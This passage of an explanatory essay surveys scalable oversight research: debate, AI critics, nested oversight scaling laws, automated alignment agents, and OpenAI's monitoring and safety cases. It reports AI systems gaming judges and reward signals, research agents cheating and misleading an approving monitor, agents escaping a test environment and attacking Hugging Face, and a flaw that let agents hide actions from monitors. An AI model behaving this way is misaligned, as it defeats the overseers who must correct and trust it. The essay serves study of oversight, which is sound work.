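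Sampling is much less useful against rare disasters. A fault rate below 1% could still mean almost 100,000 faulty actions out of 10 million. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, a supervisor would have to check about 23,000 at random for a 90% chance of seeing one. If a single such action could do serious and irreversible harm, denying agents permission to take it would be safer than relying on a sample to find it.

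## Can AI assistance let people supervise systems more capable than themselves?

Checking a random sample saves time, but it doesn't help a reviewer recognise a mistake that is too subtle for them. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help reviewers catch such mistakes, usually by giving AI systems part of the reviewer's work. Researchers hope that any ceiling on oversight will rise with AI ability, because progress in AI also improves reviewers' tools.

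An AI assistant good enough to check another system may be just as hard to trust as that system. If people had to take the assistant's word for everything, they would still be relying on an AI they couldn't check. The main proposals therefore try to arrange the work so that people can benefit from assistants they don't fully trust.

### Splitting a task into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification. A person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can handle harder subquestions, so the person can use it to answer even harder questions.

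Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way each time, and someone wants to know where the card in position 5 will be after 64 shuffles. They could ask one copy of an AI model where that card will be after 32 shuffles. If the answer is position 17, they ask another copy where a card in position 17 will be after 32 more. The model learned to answer 32-shuffle questions by combining answers about 16 shuffles, and so on down to a single shuffle, which anyone can look up, so nobody has to follow all 64 shuffles.

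Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, including one much like this. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up realistic tasks.

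Some tasks will be hard to split. People who each check one part may miss a problem that arises only from two parts together, as can happen when a team of readers divides up an agent's output. Small chances of error also add up. If an answer depends on 64 subanswers, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is only about a 53% chance that all of them are.

Christiano and colleagues also expect the trained model to solve problems in its own way, generally without following the person's subquestions. The subquestions therefore explain how the model learned but not how it reaches a particular answer.

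### AI critics

An AI critic looks for flaws in a piece of work and points them out to the person judging it. This is useful because checking an objection is often much easier than thinking of it. For example, a critic could have exposed the mistake in Java's search program by suggesting the values low = 1,200,000,000 and high = 1,400,000,000, whose sum wraps round to −1,694,967,296. A reviewer would then only have to check the program on this input instead of judging whether it works on every input.

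Researchers at OpenAI tested AI critics on summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and computer code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes this work as showing that AI critics help people find flaws but sometimes invent them. A reviewer can usually dismiss an invented flaw after checking it. But as with inspections for hidden goals, finding no flaws is weak evidence that none exist unless the reviewer knows how often the critic misses real ones.

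Elasky and colleagues also ran their own experiments with weaker AI models as judges. A stronger model solved coding or logic problems and defended its answers, and the judge decided whether each answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. The critic made no significant difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise its opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but plausibly a critic helps only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge checks what it says.

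### How a debate narrows a question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so each system should get better at exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

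Irving and colleagues explain how this could work with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64. There are really 18, but the judge doesn't want to test all 64 numbers. The rules require Alice to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 11 in the first half and 8 in the second, and the judge confirms that these add up to 19. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The other system, Bob, challenges the count for the second half, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

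| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge now only has to check whether 57 is prime. It is 3 × 19, so Alice loses. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob could not have won, because every count he challenged would have been correct. Alice would have to halve a range of about a billion numbers 30 times, so the judge would check 30 sums and test one number.

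A debate in ordinary language could narrow a question in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined debate between two AI systems, an author and a critic, about a large pull request. The critic claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing its steps. The critic disputes one step, which uses a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

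The judge sees only one line of argument, so the result is informative about the whole pull request only if the critic chose its best objection. If the critic overlooked a serious flaw and argued about a trivial one, the judge could decide correctly on the trivial flaw and still approve bad code.

### What the theory promises

Without help, a judge with limited time can settle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as whether a Sudoku solution is correct. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are roughly the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, such as whether the first player can force a win at Go within a limited number of moves. Nobody could examine all the possible games, but two perfect players could settle the question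 by playing one, and the judge would only have to know the rules and count the score.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge would have to read. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with about a billion simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge needs 30 bits to identify Bob's step and 3 more to check it:

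bits read = log₂(number of steps) + 3.

At about 5 bits per word of English, 33 bits is fewer than seven words. Doubling the length of the calculation would add one bit.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

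Debate also needs some evidence that the debaters can't falsify, such as the version number in the coding example. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, this evidence was pixels from images of handwritten digits. A simple AI judge had to identify each digit from only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when AI debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter any.

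### Flaws that neither side can find

In the example with primes, Bob always knew which half contained the mistake. A real AI system may be able to tell that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but there is no known quick way to find its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but most arguments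 have no such test.

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and has to defend that view in the next round. The final round compares the estimate with a human judgement.

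If one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither side knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low and she gains little. If she does the same in the next round, he will be wrong by at most about 1 point. Alice can no longer win with a flaw that nobody can find, because she has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong.

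The proof that honesty wins under these rules depends on several assumptions. An honest Alice has to know whether every smaller claim she makes is true. Each claim must also divide into only a few others, because the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with their number. The judge has to be right about the small questions at the end.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that slight doubts about its parts don't add up to serious doubt about its conclusion. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works. Fifteen of the 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the conclusion is fairly stable. An argument with 100 essential steps is much less stable, because if each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is only a 37% chance that they are all right. Bob can defeat such an argument by expressing a little doubt about every step, even if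 the argument is correct.

The method therefore tends to reject correct but fragile arguments rather than accept false ones. That is the safer mistake, but it could make the method less useful for long chains of reasoning, where people need help most. The original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

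### Experiments with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) asked human judges questions about a story they couldn't read. In one condition, two human debaters who had the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. In the other, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

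In both studies, the debaters could help simply by quoting passages the judge hadn't seen. This is useful when a reviewer has too much to read, but it is different from helping them follow an argument that is too difficult. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary situation, in which people know which answer the AI system prefers. They asked 192 people to discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Someone who simply agreed with it would have scored 75%, so discussion was worthwhile only if people did better than that.

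Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a promising earlier experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

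The newest trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and 507 people as judges across five experiments. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic aircraft had never existed, then read two AI systems arguing about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for such aircraft or only supported early research.

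Judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, after they read a debate on the question they had to answer. It did not change significantly after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A significant rise in one group but not the other does not by itself prove that debate is better, especially in groups of only about 100 people.

A more serious concern is that the judges were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, when guessing between the two answers would have made them wrong half the time. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but these were only about 28% of the total. A company could perhaps use confidence to decide which cases need an expert, but it could not safely rely on these judges alone. The judges were members of the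 public who had read a few hundred words on an unfamiliar topic, so trained reviewers might do better.

### AI judges

People can't judge every debate needed to train a model, so developers would probably use weaker AI models to judge most of them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When the judge could see all the information the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

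Carro and colleagues found equally mixed results with newer models. In tests without instructions to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Debate did not reliably help the weaker judges, which is a problem because they are the ones that need help.

Debate may have a more important effect during training. A model trained on a weaker AI judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the models in Wen's experiment learned to exploit hurried people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Google model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, using a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

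Without a critic, the judge approved more and more of the model's solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also didn't collapse as training continued with the critic, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

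However, in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limiting critics to 150 words solved this, but it also prevented them from making complicated points clearly. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters.

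### Is the truth more persuasive?

Debate also depends on people being able to resist a skilled but dishonest debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. AI systems moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare. In another study, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

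The policies had no agreed right answer and nobody was there to rebut the AI, so this result does not show that lies beat the truth. If a persuader can move people equally far in either direction, a single persuader who is wrong half the time will mislead them about half the time. Two equally skilled persuaders on opposite sides would largely cancel out, leaving the judge with their original view. The persuasion result is therefore a stronger argument against relying on one AI adviser than against debate. But debate can improve on the judge's original view only if the honest side has an advantage.

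There is some evidence that AI assistance can let people supervise more capable systems. Carro and colleagues report that judges in Khan's study became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helps the honest side more. But Carro's team got less encouraging results when it had AI judges discuss a debate among themselves. In groups of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one only 18% of the time. These judges had been instructed to hold particular beliefs, so the result may have little bearing on people.

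Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's advantage to how much information it can provide. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Word limits may therefore protect human judges as well as AI ones. They would not help a human critic who has to argue against an unrestricted AI system and might lose even with the better case.

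### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, could outperform the weaker model. The weaker model stood in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. This kind of training does not help the supervisor judge better.

The student can surpass the teacher because it already knows a lot from its earlier training. Suppose the teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gets 15% of them wrong at random. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the easiest thing for the student to learn is the real difference between praise and criticism. In Burns's experiments, GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With the best methods, it often came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its teacher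 but below its own full ability.

However, if the teacher always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the student may learn to do the same. *EnsemW2S* (2024) describes a way to improve supervision by combining several weak teachers, which should help most when they make different mistakes. But people may make similar mistakes when judging advanced AI work, since a persuasive wrong answer is likely to fool many of them.

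### What developers use now

Developers already use simple forms of AI assistance. Elasky and colleagues explain that when a program can't check a model's work, developers train the model by relying heavily on ratings from experts, language models or both. AI tools also review code, including at the company He and colleagues studied, and OpenAI uses AI monitors to read its models' chains of thought. In most of these cases, one AI system checks another and no opponent challenges the checker's verdict.

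Full debate still appears to be mainly a research method. Even the Google DeepMind training runs were experiments on problems with known answers. But developers may not need long debates to get much of the benefit. In experiments by Elasky's team, judges did about as well with a single independent critique as they did when the debaters replied to each other. A single critique also uses fewer resources and is easier to add to ordinary review.

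Elasky's team suggest testing whether such a critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge checks its objections, before anyone relies on it. A company could run both tests on past work whose faults it already knows. It would be harder to test the critic on work that no person can judge, because nobody would know which of its objections were right.

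## Does assisted oversight keep pace as the gap in capability widens?

An AI critic that helps people check one model may be of little use for checking a much stronger one. Oversight can keep pace only if it still works as the capability gap grows, or if supervisors improve fast enough to keep the gap small. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify both possibilities in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

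### Oversight as a game

They treat oversight as a game between two players. The supervised system tries to get away with something, such as hiding a flaw in a program, and the supervisor tries to stop it. Each player has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, and the difference between the ratings gives the odds:

chance that the supervisor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the system's rating minus the supervisor's. If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the system is 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A lead of 200 points leaves the supervisor with 24%, and a lead of 800 with 1%.

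A model that is better at most things isn't necessarily better at this game, so Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a supervisor and another as an opponent. They compared both ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers.

They expected the rating to be flat among models too weak to play the game at all, then to rise in a straight line:

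rating in the game = lowest rating + slope × (general ability − minimum ability needed).

Once a model has mastered the game, more ability makes no difference and the line is flat again. To test this, the researchers had models write programs for a counting game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds next, the player can add enough to make the two moves sum to 5. A model that finds this strategy can't get any better at the game. The results had roughly the expected shape, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

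A supervisor who has mastered a task, such as checking a finished Sudoku, is in a strong position because the other side gains nothing from being cleverer. Where neither side has mastered the task, the supervisor's chance of winning depends on how much each side's rating in the game rises with its general ability. If both ratings follow the same line with a slope of 1, a system with 400 points more general ability has a 400-point lead in the game, and the supervisor has a 9% chance of winning. If the slope is a half, the lead falls to 200 points and the supervisor's chance rises to 24%.

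### Who gains more from being cleverer?

Engels and colleagues had AI models play both sides of four games. Mafia is a party game about identifying a secret enemy. In Debate, the supervisor is the judge, and in Backdoor Code, the supervisor looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company.

In Debate and Wargames, models with greater general ability were better supervisors but hardly better opponents. In Mafia they were better at both, but improved more as supervisors. Oversight would get easier in these three games if supervisors and the systems they supervise became more capable together. Backdoor Code is more worrying, because ability helped the model hiding the flaw much more than the one looking for it. But stronger models did better in that role mainly because more of their flaws worked, and their working flaws were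 no better hidden than those of weaker models.

### Crossing the gap in steps

Nested oversight is meant to replace one large capability gap with several smaller ones. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single leap would be, but every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

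In the table's example, the final system has 400 points more general ability than the first supervisor, and both slopes are 1. When a supervisor and its opponent have equal ability, they are equally likely to win the even game, but the supervisor has a 400-point advantage in the other game.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Even game | Game that favours the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
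| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

With two steps in the favourable game, the supervisor is 200 points ahead at each step and wins each one 76% of the time, so the chance of winning both is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. A third step adds more risk than it removes. In the even game, a single step is best, even though the chance of winning it is only 9%. Engels and colleagues found the best number of steps by calculating this product for every number from 1 to 20.

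For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates generally fall as the gap grows. The Debate rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a supervisor who acted at random would almost never win the other games. At this gap, the debates therefore helped the judge very little.

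At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. Human supervisors have no Chatbot Arena rating, so the estimates don't show how far ahead of people a system could be before oversight failed.

Engels and colleagues measured single games, fitted straight lines to the ratings, and used them to calculate how chains of oversight would perform, without running any chains. The games are simple, and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and any failure as final, although a real company might discover a failure later and repair it.

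The least realistic assumption is that a system becomes trustworthy once its supervisor wins the game. A supervisor who catches a model hiding a flaw in a program should conclude that the model is not trustworthy. Its developer would then have to retrain it and find out whether the retraining worked, which is harder than winning the game.

In practice, companies would repeat the whole process for each new system, so small risks would accumulate. If each round had a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control and there was one round a month, the chance of avoiding one would fall to about half after 69 months, or just under six years.

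### When supervisors have the same blind spots

A company could try to catch more harmful actions by having several AI systems check the same work. Suppose each of three supervisors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. But if half of each one's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss 5% of harmful actions, which is 50 times as many. A fourth supervisor with the same blind spot would miss those actions too.

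The same weakness could undermine nested oversight. If every model in the chain fails to detect a certain kind of mistake, such mistakes can pass through every step.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so one would expect them to match on 82%. A standard correction for this is

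similarity = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that always match score 1. Goel's team refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. All nine AI judges in the study also had some preference for models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

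These models are now old, and multiple-choice mistakes may be a poor guide to how agents fail on long tasks. The study also doesn't prove that similarity causes the favouritism. But it gives companies a good reason to check whether their supervisors miss the same things before counting them as separate safeguards.

### Automating the research

The strongest evidence that tools can keep pace comes from AI systems that do alignment research, the study of how to make AI behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users who are wrong, and making claims that a source doesn't support.

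Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before testing it. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, if a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the scores from three to five tests so that a method got zero overall unless it improved the result on every test. It also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

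The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the researchers had hidden from them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one test to work on, their gains did not carry over to other tests, so their success depended partly on people having chosen several good tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with AI safety research experience for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

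As the paper acknowledges, this was not a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. Perhaps more tellingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

In one experiment, the supervisor was less capable than the system it worked on, as human supervisors may be in future. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the 72% of the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. But the capability gap was tiny, with scores of 156 and 158 on an index of general ability. Sonnet could also keep adjusting the data to raise the score on this same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well it aligned the model.

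### Who checked the automated researchers?

Claude also did much of the checking. Before each training run, one Opus 4.8 monitor checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as the use of test data, and another compared the code with the agent's paper. After the run, a monitor searched the agent's work, including its chain of thought, for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

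These checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve its plan.

The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only the cheating that Claude recognised. The researcher and the checker were the same model, so they could easily have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. However, the results didn't depend only on the monitors, because the operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach and some tests used fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

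People could have checked more of this work themselves. One person could read 1,601 short papers, at ten minutes each, in 267 hours, or just under seven working weeks. That reader would learn whether the methods made sense but would still need help to check whether the code matched the papers.

### What a good score leaves open

Chen's agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that some of the most important parts of alignment research are different because a developer can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. The developer has to measure something safer, such as how honestly the system answers questions, and judge what the result implies about more dangerous situations.

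Experts can be wrong about such judgements even when they agree. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments showed that the physicists were wrong, but a developer who mistakenly releases a dangerous system may not get the chance to learn from the mistake.

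Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval can leave in place the mistakes that people don't notice, as in Wen's experiment. An AI system may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

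Correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each find that a model is safe, and each such finding is twice as likely if the model really is safe. If the odds were even beforehand and the studies are independent, the odds are now 2¹⁰ to 1 that the model is safe, which leaves about a 0.1% risk that it is unsafe. But if all ten studies depend on the same assumption and would therefore all reach the same result, they provide no more evidence than one study, so the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%.

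Bowkis and colleagues think existing scalable oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to handle mistakes in how much confidence a set of claims justifies together. Debate can help a judge find a single false claim in an argument, but in these cases every claim may be true. More automated research could make the problem worse, because the agents may be copies of one model and people would have many more studies to combine.

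### Automated monitoring at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". At about the same time, the company's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

By then, OpenAI had automated much of its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. AI reviewers then read the model's reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can go through the full record and decide whether to alert a person.

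When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, this system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had needed nine days to trace the real attack. The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened, so a real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

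Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This rule is sensible for people supervising a model they may not understand, because they can stop it without first working out what it is doing.

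### Safety cases

A monitor watches for trouble during training, but someone still has to decide whether it should go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context.

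A safety case for a training run might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. That claim could depend on three others: that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it does, and that someone will stop it in time. The developer would need evidence for each. A reviewer could then see how a weak piece of evidence would affect the main claim, which is much harder to see from unorganized test results.

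According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and checks of the training data by both people and AI. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

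By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each model moved to the next stage. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine these decisions, but both are part of OpenAI.

Outside reviewers have found problems that OpenAI's own monitoring missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified this.

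### What people still have to understand

When AI does most of the checking, people need to know what the checks establish, even if they don't follow every one. For Chen's agents, that means knowing which behaviour each test measures and which failures have no test. Without a test for a failure, the agents have no score to improve, and people who look only at the scores may never notice that the test is missing.

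People also need to know which results depend on the same assumption, because otherwise they could count related results as independent evidence. This is difficult with thousands of results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate AI system would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. If it succeeded, people could read a few studies instead of thousands. However, they would still have to check whether the original conclusions were right, because the new studies could reproduce any mistakes in them.

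Overseers also need a realistic idea of what they and their AI assistants miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which an agent hides errors in a collection of research papers and reviewers look for them with AI help. They also suggest giving non-specialists questions that specialists can already answer, to see whether the non-specialists reach the same answers with AI help. A company could repeat both exercises with each new generation of models. If its reviewers found fewer of the errors than before, it would have a warning that its oversight was falling behind before it relied on those reviewers to approve the next model.

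## Would smaller or more legible systems stay within human limits?

If reviewers began to find fewer of the planted errors, a company could delay its next model until they caught up, or build one that was easier to review. People who favour restraint disagree about what form it should take. Some want to be able to read a model's reasoning, others want each system to have only a narrow job, and others want a legal limit on the computing power used for training. A system could meet one of these demands and fail the rest, and even a system with few parameters can produce more work than anyone can check.

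### Four rules instead of a black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can take in more than 130 facts, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin's group had a program search data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that would do the same job. It found these:

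1. If the defendant is a man aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A lawyer can apply it in seconds, notice that the file gives the wrong age, and object that the first rule treats young men more harshly than young women.

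Rudin distrusts explanations that developers add to a black box after building it. If an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. If a black box assesses defendants and the explanation agrees with it in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about one defendant in ten. Yampolskiy describes a similar dilemma between accurate and understandable explanations, but Rudin draws the more practical conclusion that developers should replace the black box.

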